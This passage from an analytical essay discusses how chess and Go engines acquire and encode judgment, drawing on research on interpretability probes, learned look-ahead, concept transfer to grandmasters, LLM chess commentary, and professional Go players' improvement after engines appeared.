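*Stop Regressing* (2024) improved on this result using the same kind of Stockfish data. Ruoss and colleagues had divided the range of possible values into bands and trained the network to pick the right one, which penalised near misses as heavily as large errors. The new method spread the target over neighbouring bands. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the original network had outperformed AlphaZero without search, and the new one closed the gap to AlphaZero using 400 search simulations. At the speed it reached in its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero would run that many in a small fraction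 of a second. Puzzles are also easier than games, since each has a solution to find.

Judgment can sometimes correctly assess a position that search handles badly. In a fortress, the weaker side has a set-up that the stronger side can never break, despite its extra material. A search can go through one plan after another without reaching a position that shows the game is drawn. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example where its network found the only drawing move and correctly evaluated the position as drawn. The example was chosen to illustrate what the network can do, so it does not show how often the network recognises a fortress.

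Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design, is more relevant here because its networks did learn through self-play. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies one of these networks, BT4, and rates its policy network at grandmaster level without search. The paper's own match only weakly supports this rating. BT4 won all five games against a person rated above 2,100, but grandmasters are usually rated 2,500 or more. A player rated 2,300 would have up to a one in four chance of the same result.

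*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) again used Stockfish as the teacher, this time version 17, and tested a searchless network on unfamiliar positions, including shuffled starting positions, which it had trouble with. "Searchless" means only that the program around the network does no search. The network itself may still do some calculation, since researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside networks of this kind.

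### Graepel's argument about move 37

Thore Graepel, who co-wrote both AlphaGo papers, objects to the story that move 37, the engine's most famous move, was a flash of machine intuition. He explains why in "Don't be fooled: LLMs don't reason", an essay about large language models published in MIT Technology Review in October 2026. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) gives a detailed account of the essay in Chinese. Graepel identifies AlphaGo's intuition with its policy network, which would have passed over the move. Search found the move by working out where it led. He thinks AlphaGo needed both, because search alone could not have coped with the number of possibilities in Go.

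Graepel argues that language models have only the intuitive half of what AlphaGo had. When a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, it is still predicting the next piece of text, with no separate mechanism to check the steps. It keeps no explicit record of which beliefs are established and which are doubtful. Its knowledge is not separate from its way of using that knowledge, and it often invents its explanations afterwards. AlphaGo kept a tree of all the variations it had examined, with the networks' assessments attached. Graepel wants general AI systems to keep a similar record and to include a separate evaluator that scores each step by how much uncertainty it removes.

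David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, replied on X that the same complaints apply to people, and asked whether he himself could reason by this standard. Graepel answered that people don't reason well on their own either, but do much better with pen and paper, and better still if they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud wrote that giving language models similar tools should then produce real reasoning by Graepel's definition, and asked whether Graepel planned to do this.

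Graepel had left Google DeepMind to start a company, Metis Reasoning, which launched publicly later that month. Constantin (2026), in *Metis Reasoning*, quotes a co-founder as saying that the arguments models come up with "basically can't be trusted". The company was reportedly raising a large round of venture capital (Butcher, 2026, *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*). Graepel therefore stands to gain if people believe that current models lack something AlphaGo had. He may still be right, and anyone can check what he says about AlphaGo against its published design.

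Duvenaud's objection is a good one for language models. Michael Redmond cannot retrieve the reading behind his own intuition, and nobody concludes that he is unable to reason about Go. How well a language model reasons must be judged from what it can do, which cannot be determined from AlphaGo's design. But Duvenaud did not dispute the account of move 37, which is the part relevant to learned judgment in engines.

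Graepel is right that the policy network alone would almost certainly have played a different move. However, the low probability it gave the move AlphaGo played meant only that people would rarely choose that move. AlphaGo's estimates of whether a move was good came from other parts of the system, and Graepel gives them too little weight.

If Hassabis is right that move 37 proved useful about a hundred moves later, the search had to stop at positions where the outcome was still unsettled. AlphaGo then depended on the value network and the fast, crude simulated games to judge those positions. Silver and colleagues tested versions that used only one of these methods, and the version that combined them won at least 95 percent of its games against the others. The search therefore led AlphaGo to consider move 37, but learned judgment played a large part in the decision to play it.

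It is uncertain how much move 37 owed to search and how much to the networks. For one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues published separate maps of the priors, the value network's estimates, the results of the crude games and the visit counts. The same maps for move 37 would help to settle this. If the value network already rated the position highly just after the move, one of AlphaGo's two kinds of intuition favoured the move from the start. If its estimates rose only many moves later, Graepel's account would be much closer to the truth.

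The search tree is also harder to inspect than his argument requires. A person can follow any branch move by move and see why a capture fails. But a branch that stops before the end of the game ends in an estimate, half of which comes from the value network, and the tree contains no reasons for that number.

### Calculation stored in the network

Intuition and calculation are harder to separate in AlphaGo Zero, because the policy learns from the search. Suppose that a move early in a training game has a prior p of 0.01, but the search evaluates the resulting positions favorably and gives the move 800 of the 1,600 visits. The training target π for that move is then 0.5. Minimizing the policy term of the loss function, −π·log p, raises the network's raw score for the move in proportion to π − p, here 0.49, and lowers the scores of moves whose share of the visits was smaller than their prior.

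Graepel's point about move 37 therefore applies to the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol, which got its priors from human games. AlphaGo Zero's policy network would tend to assign a good move a low probability only until it had been trained on search results that favored the move.

The same process can make an oversight worse. In the even game described earlier, the odd move has a prior of 0.0001 and gets no visits in 1,600 simulations. Its training target is therefore 0, which pushes its prior lower still. To counter this, Silver and colleagues mixed random noise into the priors at the start of each self-play search, using three parts prior to one part noise. Most of the noise falls on a handful of moves, which can each gain a percentage point or more. If the noise raises the odd move's prior to 0.01, the move gets its first visit after a few dozen visits to the natural move, and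 the search can evaluate it.

The fully trained network learned from 29 million games of self-play. If a game lasts about 150 moves, its training involved some seven trillion simulations, all of which helped to choose the moves or set the training targets. The raw network's rating of 3,055 therefore measures how well it plays without searching during a game, but not how well it would play if it had never learned from search.

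AlphaGo's value network also learned from earlier calculation. Dean points out that it would ideally estimate the chance of winning against the strongest possible opponent, but nobody has data for that. DeepMind instead trained it on games played by the self-play policy. A single estimate from the network was nearly as accurate as playing games to the end with that policy, and took 15,000 times less computation. For the match with Lee, DeepMind trained the network on fast games played by the whole program, including its search, and repeated the procedure several times. So the network that judged the positions after move 37 had learned partly from the results of earlier searches.

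The policy network that beat Pachi is the closest example here to judgment acquired without search. DeepMind did not use search at either stage of its training. It reached about 3 dan, well below AlphaGo Zero's raw network, but it was also much smaller, with 13 layers compared with about 80. The people it imitated had usually read ahead before choosing their moves, so some of their calculation probably went into the network.

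## Whether an engine's knowledge can be put into words

AlphaZero's network outputs only move probabilities and a value estimate, so it cannot give reasons. It cannot explain whatever lay behind its long-term sacrifices, but it also cannot state what every beginner can, such as that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

An engine doesn't explain its moves, whatever it has learned, so the lack of an explanation isn't evidence that its knowledge can't be put into words. To find out whether the knowledge is inarticulable or just unstated, researchers have to look for it inside the network, then test whether a person or another program can learn it and use it in new positions. They have tried both with chess engines.

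### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

As a position passes through the network, each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, called activations. A concept probe is a simple formula used to test whether a concept can be predicted from these numbers. To probe for the bishop pair, researchers label many positions 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 if not. They run the positions through the network, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the label. Then they test the formula on positions that were not used to fit it.

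The formula has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the answer itself, and its success would then show nothing about the network. A weighted sum can extract only information that the network already holds in an easily readable form.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every concept at every layer and at many stages of training. The concepts were the components of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and 116 others that they programmed themselves. They trained each probe on at most 100,000 positions from human games and scored it on 30,000 more. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled the score so that guessing earns 0 and 90 percent correct answers earn 0.8. They also fitted probes to the bare position and to an untrained network, to make sure that any improvement came from what AlphaZero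 had learned.

The probes detected many human concepts in AlphaZero's self-taught network with high but imperfect accuracy. For many of these concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first ten of the 20 layers and then levelled off.

A network might hold information that it never uses, so McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from human concepts. In the simplest version they used only the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens:

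v ≈ tanh(w · d + b)

Here d lists the five differences, w gives each piece a weight, b is a constant, and tanh maps the total to a value between −1 and 1. After 128,000 training steps, the weights had settled close to the piece values in chess books. When the researchers used broader concepts instead, material and space began to matter after 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility mattered little before 32,000.

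Vladimir Kramnik, the world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the paper, described the same development in words. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. In his view, the version from 16,000 steps understood material only crudely, while the version from 32,000 steps had largely mastered it. The later version won all 100 games between the two. He thought the version from 64,000 steps was better mainly at judging king safety and long-term sacrifices. AlphaZero had therefore rediscovered much human knowledge beyond the popular openings.

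The probes reveal much less about the later layers. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to read from its activations. Stockfish's material score also became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues broke the activations down into recurring patterns without deciding beforehand what to look for, but most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained.

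In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in the searchless network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to imitate Stockfish. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent from the deeper ones. If half the test positions contain the concept, guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations".

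A probe can only find a concept that somebody has already defined, so an engine may have knowledge that probes miss because nobody has put it into words. But a probe can also miss a concept for other reasons. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* notes that networks compress many features into the same activations, which can hide a concept that is present. The last layers also have to turn an assessment into a move, and may drop information they no longer need. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found this pattern in Leela Chess Zero, where information about future moves became easier to read through most of the network and then much harder to read at the last layer.

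Some of an engine's preferences may have no reason behind them. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, a knight move and a pawn move, which many players today consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs of AlphaZero that started from different random weights. In two of them, the network gave the knight move a probability of about 90 percent and the pawn move less than 5. In the other two, it gave the pawn move more than 85 percent and the knight move less than 8. Each network strongly favored one move, but there is probably no reason why it favored that move over the other.

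### Look-ahead without a search

McGrath and colleagues also examined the largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's overall score. In twelve positions, the probe rated White's chances far higher than Stockfish's own evaluation did. In all twelve, White could capture the black queen during an exchange. Stockfish handles such captures in its search rather than its evaluation, but AlphaZero's network seemed to have already taken them into account.

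Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this idea in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using Leela's policy network with the search switched off. They collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a smaller version of it does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both players' moves.

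Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, which allows an experiment called activation patching. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a version of it with one small change that strongly affected the network's choice of move. They then reran the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered version. If the network relied on information stored there, the winning move should become less probable.

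At the tenth layer, replacing the activations on the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the winning first move by a factor of about 6.5 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13. Leaving out the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 percent.

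Jenner and colleagues then traced how this information reaches the decision. The network's attention weights control how much information each square takes from every other, and one of them often links the third move's square to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million, was enough in more than a tenth of the puzzles to bring a 50 percent probability down to 18 percent or lower. They also fitted a probe that uses the first move to predict where the third will land. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the same probe on a network with random weights.

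In these positions, the raw network partly works out where a move leads, so its output is not pure intuition, if intuition means recognising a good move without doing so. This also bears on whether the knowledge can be put into words, because "the rook mates on h4" is the sort of reason a chess book would give for the knight move. The network cannot output this reason, but part of it can be recovered from the activations.

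Jenner and colleagues chose positions that are hard to solve without looking ahead. They make no claim about quiet positions with many reasonable moves, where players talk most about intuition. They also followed only one line of play from each position and could not describe the network's procedure exactly.

Cruz extended the work to longer puzzles and found signs of the fifth and seventh moves in the network, though the seventh seemed close to the limit. In puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares in one line often made the network switch to the other. The results varied widely by type of puzzle.

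The network can produce the right move in an earlier layer and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) turned the activations at each layer into move probabilities, as if the network ended there. They found 8,648 hard puzzles in which an earlier layer gave the solution but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 that the network solved by similar criteria. Almost nine in ten of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The failed puzzles still showed signs of look-ahead, and in 97 percent of them the network's own value estimate favoured the right move over the one it played.

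Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers lean toward safe play. They tested this by adjusting the activations to weaken that tendency, and the network then solved 72 percent of the puzzles it had lost. Their hypothesis described the engine's judgment in ordinary language and correctly predicted the effect of changing the network.

### Extracting a concept nobody has named

These experiments all began with something people could already describe. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and humans lack, and then tried to teach it to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025; first released as a preprint in 2023).

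They started with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the engine, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Whatever separates the two versions must have come late in training, so it is less likely to be elementary. For each position, AlphaZero's search supplies the line it prefers and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that the preferred line contains more of some concept, at every step, than the inferior lines do. They represented the concept as a vector v, with one weight for each activation in a layer, and found it by solving

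minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here z⁺(t) stands for the activations t moves into the preferred line, z⁻(t) for those at the same point in an inferior line, and ‖v‖₁ for the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros satisfies the condition as written, so a solver also needs a constraint that sets a minimum gap between the two sides.

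Suppose a layer has only three activations, with values 4, 7 and 2 in the preferred line and 4, 3 and 5 in the inferior one, and the required gap is 1. The solution with the smallest total weight puts 0.25 on the second activation and nothing on the others, because the lines differ most there. A real layer has thousands of activations, and each step of each inferior line adds another condition. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck on an answer that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

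Schut and colleagues searched the layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games. In layer 19, for example, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, while those from the grandmasters' games spanned 7,857. The extra directions are a rough sign that AlphaZero's games contain something the grandmasters' games do not.

The method produces many vectors that are useless or apply to only one position, so the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught to a weaker network. For each concept, they collected example positions in which its vector satisfied the same inequalities along AlphaZero's preferred line. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of the examples. The researchers trained the student to imitate the final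 version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.

For the concepts shown, the student improved more after studying examples of the concept than after studying random positions from AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, it performed as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

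The last filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations, first using its own games and then using human games. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the better fit, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

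The novelty filter is objective but narrow. It tests whether a vector fits the engine's games better than grandmasters' games, with both measured inside AlphaZero's network. It cannot show that no human has had the idea, and Schut and colleagues accept that many of the concepts are related to familiar ones.

### Four grandmasters

The students in the final test were four of the world's best players, all of whom held or had held a world championship title. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger's review of the preprint, lists them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published paper does not identify who got which score.

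Each grandmaster worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
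|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 out of 51 (47 percent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the result far beyond chance. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one measurement. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error would make it.

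A larger problem is that the study had no control group. No players solved both sets of puzzles with unrelated lines, or no lines, to study in between. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages may simply have prompted the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, but they think grandmasters are less prone to this than weaker players because grandmasters look for such moves all the time. The researchers did include a control for the student network, which they also trained on random positions. A similar control for the grandmasters would have done much to show whether they learned the concepts from AlphaZero's lines.

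Another of the blogger's doubts concerns a puzzle in which the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, so that Black would chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. Several moves later White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White then stands better if the pawn is on h6, because the black king is exposed, but is losing if the pawn is still on h7.

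Any strong player knows the idea of provoking a weakness. According to the blogger, humans often recognise a concept but still reject the move because they miss something deep in the variations, such as this queen sacrifice. If so, the grandmaster knew the concept but didn't calculate far enough. That would explain the low scores before study better than the rise afterwards, since a few puzzles are unlikely to make a world champion much better at calculating. But the puzzles could teach a player which surprising moves are worth calculating, which is close to what AlphaZero's priors do for its search.

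### Learning from examples

The researchers never told the grandmasters what any of the concepts were. They gave the puzzles no labels, and their method does not produce a description, so the players had only the positions and AlphaZero's lines to learn from. Chess coaches also teach with sets of puzzles, but they normally announce the theme.

Schut and colleagues tried to describe some concepts in the paper. In one example, AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, although most players would keep attacking Black's weakened king. Withdrawing the queen is the only way to keep its advantage. The researchers describe this concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the board, and warn that such labels oversimplify. They describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using tactical motifs and the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive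 ends, a description that would fit thousands of grandmaster games. They admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles they print for this concept have in common.

The researchers also measured how this concept relates to named ones, and found links to space and to recapturing material. Those links help describe the concept, but a player who knew only them could not find the bishop move. Still, after studying the examples, one grandmaster improved from none of four correct to two of four on this concept.

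If the improvement was real, knowledge passed from an engine to human experts without anyone stating it. So judgment that nobody can put into words may still be teachable, as long as somebody can pick the right examples. Tsoukas's claim that tacit knowledge can only be displayed fits how the grandmasters learned. It fits the first half of the study less well, because the researchers captured each concept as a list of numbers and used the list to choose which examples to display.

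The study leaves open whether the concepts are inarticulable. Researchers could have tested this by writing the best description they could, giving it to one group of players and the examples to another, and comparing the groups' scores. Examples and explanations also overlap, since a calculated line partly explains a move by showing what happens if Black takes the pawn or chases the bishop. The grandmasters could also give reasons for individual moves. One explained that a queen move in another puzzle stopped a black knight from reaching a good square, protected a pawn and prepared a later advance. But no one has stated a general rule for when to look for such a plan.

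### Explanations written by language models

Another approach is to have a language model write the explanation. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) pairs a language model with a chess engine to annotate single moves and write commentaries on whole games. Like a good human annotator, one version writes a paragraph when king safety, pawn structure or piece coordination changes abruptly, and a single clause when a move is routine. But the commentary scores come from G-Eval, which uses a language model to grade text, and a grader that is weak at chess may reward a fluent comment that is wrong.

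*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) argues that there was no reliable way to measure how accurately a language model explains a chess move. Its method, ACT-Eval, splits a commentary into single claims and uses chess software to check those that a program can decide, such as whether a knight attacks a rook, which follows from the position, or whether White stands better, which an engine can evaluate. The method also compares the commentary with the points a human expert made about the same move.

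This should catch plain errors, but a true comment may not give the engine's reason for the move, as with the professionals' commentaries on AlphaGo. Testing whether it does would require intervening in the network, as Jenner and colleagues did. If the engine chose a bishop move to protect a pawn, disturbing the activations that represent the threat to the pawn should make the move less probable.

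*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) evaluates its model, Queen, by playing strength. Queen recommends moves and explains them. It played 32 games against eight engines of different strengths, and its rating was more than 600 points above that of one rival language model, Sol, and more than 450 above that of another, Gemini. A rating based on 32 games is imprecise, but leads this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

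Queen is still weaker than Leela. The paper describes the gap as "verbalization debt", expert knowledge that the model has not managed to put into words. That may be right, but Queen may instead understand positions less well than Leela, in which case better wording would not close the gap. A model can also play a strong move and explain it badly.

A more direct test would be to give Queen's explanations to weaker players and see whether they then find better moves in new positions than players who saw only the recommended moves. If they did, the explanations would have conveyed some of the knowledge. If players learned more from Leela's own lines than from the explanations, the size of that advantage would be a better measure of what the explanations leave out than the difference in rating.

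## What human players have learned from engines

Since 2017, professional Go players have studied with engines much stronger than they are. The engines show them moves, continuations and winning chances, but no explanations. The four chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines had no explanations either, but more than a thousand Go players have been learning this way for years. If the Go players have improved, they have learned something from the engines that nobody stated. The players may have copied particular moves, acquired some of the engines' judgment, or worked out for themselves why the moves are good.

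### Watching an engine and questioning one

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, proposed a measure they call the human-AI gap. For each move by a professional, they had Leela Zero pick its own move in the same position, then estimate the player's winning chances after each of the two:

gap = V(position after the engine's move) − V(position after the player's move)

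V is the engine's estimate, in percent, of the player's chance of winning. If the engine's move would leave the player with a 55 percent chance and the player's own move leaves 52, the gap is 3 percentage points. A gap of zero means the player played the engine's move or one the engine rates equally good.

They calculated the gap for 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals. The mean was 3.5 points and the median 1.7, so a minority of large mistakes accounts for much of the mean. They then compared three periods. The last column of the table uses a second comparison, explained below the table, and gives standard errors in brackets.

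| Period | What players could study | Gap in moves 1–50 | Change relative to players in military service |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 to March 2016 | human games | starting level | – |
| March 2016 to October 2017 | AlphaGo's moves | slightly smaller | −0.08 (0.13) |
| October 2017 to March 2020 | Leela Zero and similar engines | much smaller | −0.28 (0.09) |

South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military before they turn 29. Professionals who were serving when the engines appeared had little time to study and no powerful computer. Their gap did not shrink, while other players' gap fell by 0.28 points relative to theirs in the last period. Military service itself doesn't seem to explain this, because players who served in 2015, before strong engines existed, played about as well as before.

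Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that professionals learned little from watching AlphaGo's moves but improved once they could observe an engine's "reasoning process". The new tools displayed a set of candidate moves, the likely continuation of each, and the winning chances. Players could also try a move of their own and see how the engine would punish it. All of this output was still moves and numbers, with no reasons in words.

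Even so, being able to question an engine is a large advantage. Anyone could copy AlphaGo's early corner invasion from a game record, but eventually the opponent makes a reply that isn't in the records. A commenter on Karlsson's website makes a similar point, adding that questioning an engine helps only players strong enough to judge its answers.

The timing is weaker evidence than it appears, because the estimate for the middle period is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the later one. DeepMind released its fifty AlphaGo self-play games only in May 2017, five months before that period ended, so players had little time to absorb them. In the last period, players had more time, far more material, and an engine they could use to analyze positions.

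Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) also found that professionals learned slowly, in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They examined the first thirty moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019, comparing play before and after February 2017, when an update made Leela the first public engine stronger than the best humans. Before the update, a professional's move lowered the chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards this loss was 0.76 points smaller, a cut of about 30 percent. The estimated improvement was only about 0.2 points in the first full quarter after the update, and grew by roughly 0.12 points every quarter.

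Several other results suggest that the engines caused the improvement. Professionals chose the engine's first choice more often than before. Players under 27 improved more than older ones, and Chinese and Korean players improved more than Japanese players, who had taken less interest in AlphaGo. The 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program well below professional strength, had no visible effect on professionals' moves. Choi and colleagues have no records of who used an engine, so age and nationality are only rough proxies for engine use.

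### Memorised openings

A small gap shows that a player's moves were good, but not how the player found them. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional secretly used an engine in an online tournament match. Shin, Kim and Kim found that her gap in the first fifty moves averaged 1.0 points in that game, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 games. By this measure, she gained nearly twice as much by cheating as the average professional had gained by studying. A player who had memorised the engine's moves beforehand would have a similar gap.

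Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) tried to rule out memorisation in the largest of these studies, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They used KataGo to score more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Their decision quality index is 100 minus the gap between the human's move and KataGo's, so a move as good as KataGo's scores 100. They defined a game's novelty as 60 minus the number of the first move that had not occurred in any earlier game in their database. A game that first departs from earlier games at move 15 therefore has a novelty of 45.

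Both measures rose after strong engines appeared. Decision quality rose by about 0.6 points for moves already on record and by about 0.5 points more for novel moves. These gains continued after a player had departed from the engine's first choice, after a game's first novel move, and towards the end of the sixty moves studied. If players had only memorised the engine's moves, the improvement should have faded in unfamiliar positions, so the researchers concluded that memorisation was an unlikely explanation.

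Roughly 40 percent of all decisions in the study matched the engine's choice. A popular account by Karlsson says that 40 percent of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised, but the study's figure does not measure that.

In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), the blogger tuesdaybornwhale, a competitive Go player, objects that these tests rest on a misunderstanding of how Go players memorise. Chess players memorise positions of the whole board, so a new move really can take them beyond what they have memorised. Go players learn standard sequences for single corners, called *joseki*, which hardly affect one another early in the game.

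Suppose players know twenty good sequences for each corner. Four corners then allow 160,000 combinations, even ignoring the order in which the sequences are played, while the online database the blogger consulted holds about 80,000 games. Two players can therefore reach a position that nobody has seen before by playing only moves they know by heart. The blogger describes a practice game that left the database at move 7. By move 36, both players had still made only memorised moves for each part of the board.

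The other tests fail for similar reasons. In the opening, engines often rate more than ten moves about equally, and strong players know most of them, so a player who departs from the engine's first choice may be playing another memorised move. The blogger estimates that a tournament player makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60.

This is a convincing objection to the tests, but it doesn't show that players only memorised. They still have to decide which corner sequence suits the rest of the board, and better decisions would also raise the average. Researchers could look for positions where a stone on the far side of the board changes KataGo's top choice from a popular sequence to another. If professionals now make the same switch in those positions, and did not before 2017, they have learned more than the sequences.

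The blogger's best evidence comes from later in the game, where memory helps little. Shin, Kim and Kim found that for moves 51 to 140 the gap was the same after the release of open-source engines as before AlphaGo. Choi and colleagues found that younger players' improvement exceeded older players' by 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves, but by only 0.050 over the first 180.

Some of that decline comes from averaging over more moves. If the younger players' advantage had disappeared after move 30, averaging over 180 moves would have reduced it from 0.203 to 0.034. The reported 0.050 implies an advantage of about 0.02 points per move between moves 31 and 180, a tenth of the advantage in the opening. Much of this could come from moves 31 to 60, when players are still using standard sequences.

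Younger players' winning rate against older opponents also rose, from 53.1 percent in 2015–2016 to 58.5 percent in 2017–2019. After adjusting for rank and other factors, Choi and colleagues put the increase at 2.4 percentage points. Better opening moves accounted for about a fifth of that increase. The rest could reflect better play later in the game, or younger players maturing and older ones declining over the five years.

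The data on moves later in the game are too old to establish that professionals' play there has stayed the same. Shin, Kim and Kim's data end in March 2020, less than two and a half years after Leela Zero appeared, and Choi and colleagues' data end in 2019. The 2023 study continues to 2021 but omits everything after move 60.

The second is the use of winning percentages to measure mistakes. White receives komi, extra points to compensate for moving second. On tuesdaybornwhale's computer, raising komi from 6.5 to 7.5 points increases White's chance of winning from an empty board from 44 to 60 percent. A one-point mistake can therefore lower a player's chance of winning by about 16 percentage points in an even game, but has almost no effect on it in a game that is already decided. On the same scale, improving each of a player's first thirty moves by 0.6 percentage points adds up to 18 percentage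 points, or little more than one point of territory.

The blogger argues that the scale exaggerates early mistakes compared with late ones. The scale could also distort comparisons between periods. If players now make fewer mistakes in the opening, more of their games should still be close at move 50. Each later mistake would then reduce a player's estimated chance of winning by more percentage points than it used to, so the gap could stay the same even though players had improved. KataGo also estimates the score, so researchers could check this by measuring how many points each mistake loses.

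### The spread of engine openings

Professionals have changed which openings they play. Choi, Kang and colleagues, who studied the first thirty moves, also recorded the first eight moves played in a corner in 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021 (*The dual edges of AI*, 2025). The most popular corner sequence of the engine era was almost unknown before 2017 but soon appeared in 18.7 percent of cases. The four most common sequences together made up 8 to 13 percent of the total for about fifteen years, and then their share rose to 37 percent. The chance that two randomly chosen games had the same sequence rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20.

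The strongest players converged most. In 2021 the ten most common sequences accounted for 67 percent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 53 percent of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think stronger players understand the engines' suggestions better and know how to play on from them. The strongest players may simply study more. Convergence alone doesn't show whether they understand the sequences, because players who knew why a sequence was good would choose it as often as players who had copied it.

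How players used their time is more informative. They spent less time than before on the standard sequences and more on the rest of the game, as one would expect if they had prepared the openings at home. This shift also makes it harder to detect better judgment in the middle of the game. A player who saves ten minutes in the opening can use them to calculate later, and may find better moves without having learned anything new about those positions.

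Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, describes the engines' influence as modest and short-lived. He analyzed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, looking mainly at the first two moves. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but in later years it changed no faster than it had before AlphaGo.

This is compatible with the rapid spread of new corner sequences. The first two moves usually just claim a point in each of two corners, so looking only at them misses the exchanges that changed most. Beheim's main measure of change also compares each period with the one before, so a return to its old level may mean that players settled on the new openings rather than going back to the old ones.

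*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines how many unsettled parts of the board depend on one another at once. It goes beyond the opening to cover the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026. For each position, the researchers used KataGo to estimate which side would end up owning each point. They then added a stone at a random empty point, and repeated this many times to see which groups and contested areas changed together. These connections form a network, and its "tension" is the largest eigenvalue of the table of connection strengths. Tension is high when a single move can affect many parts of the board.

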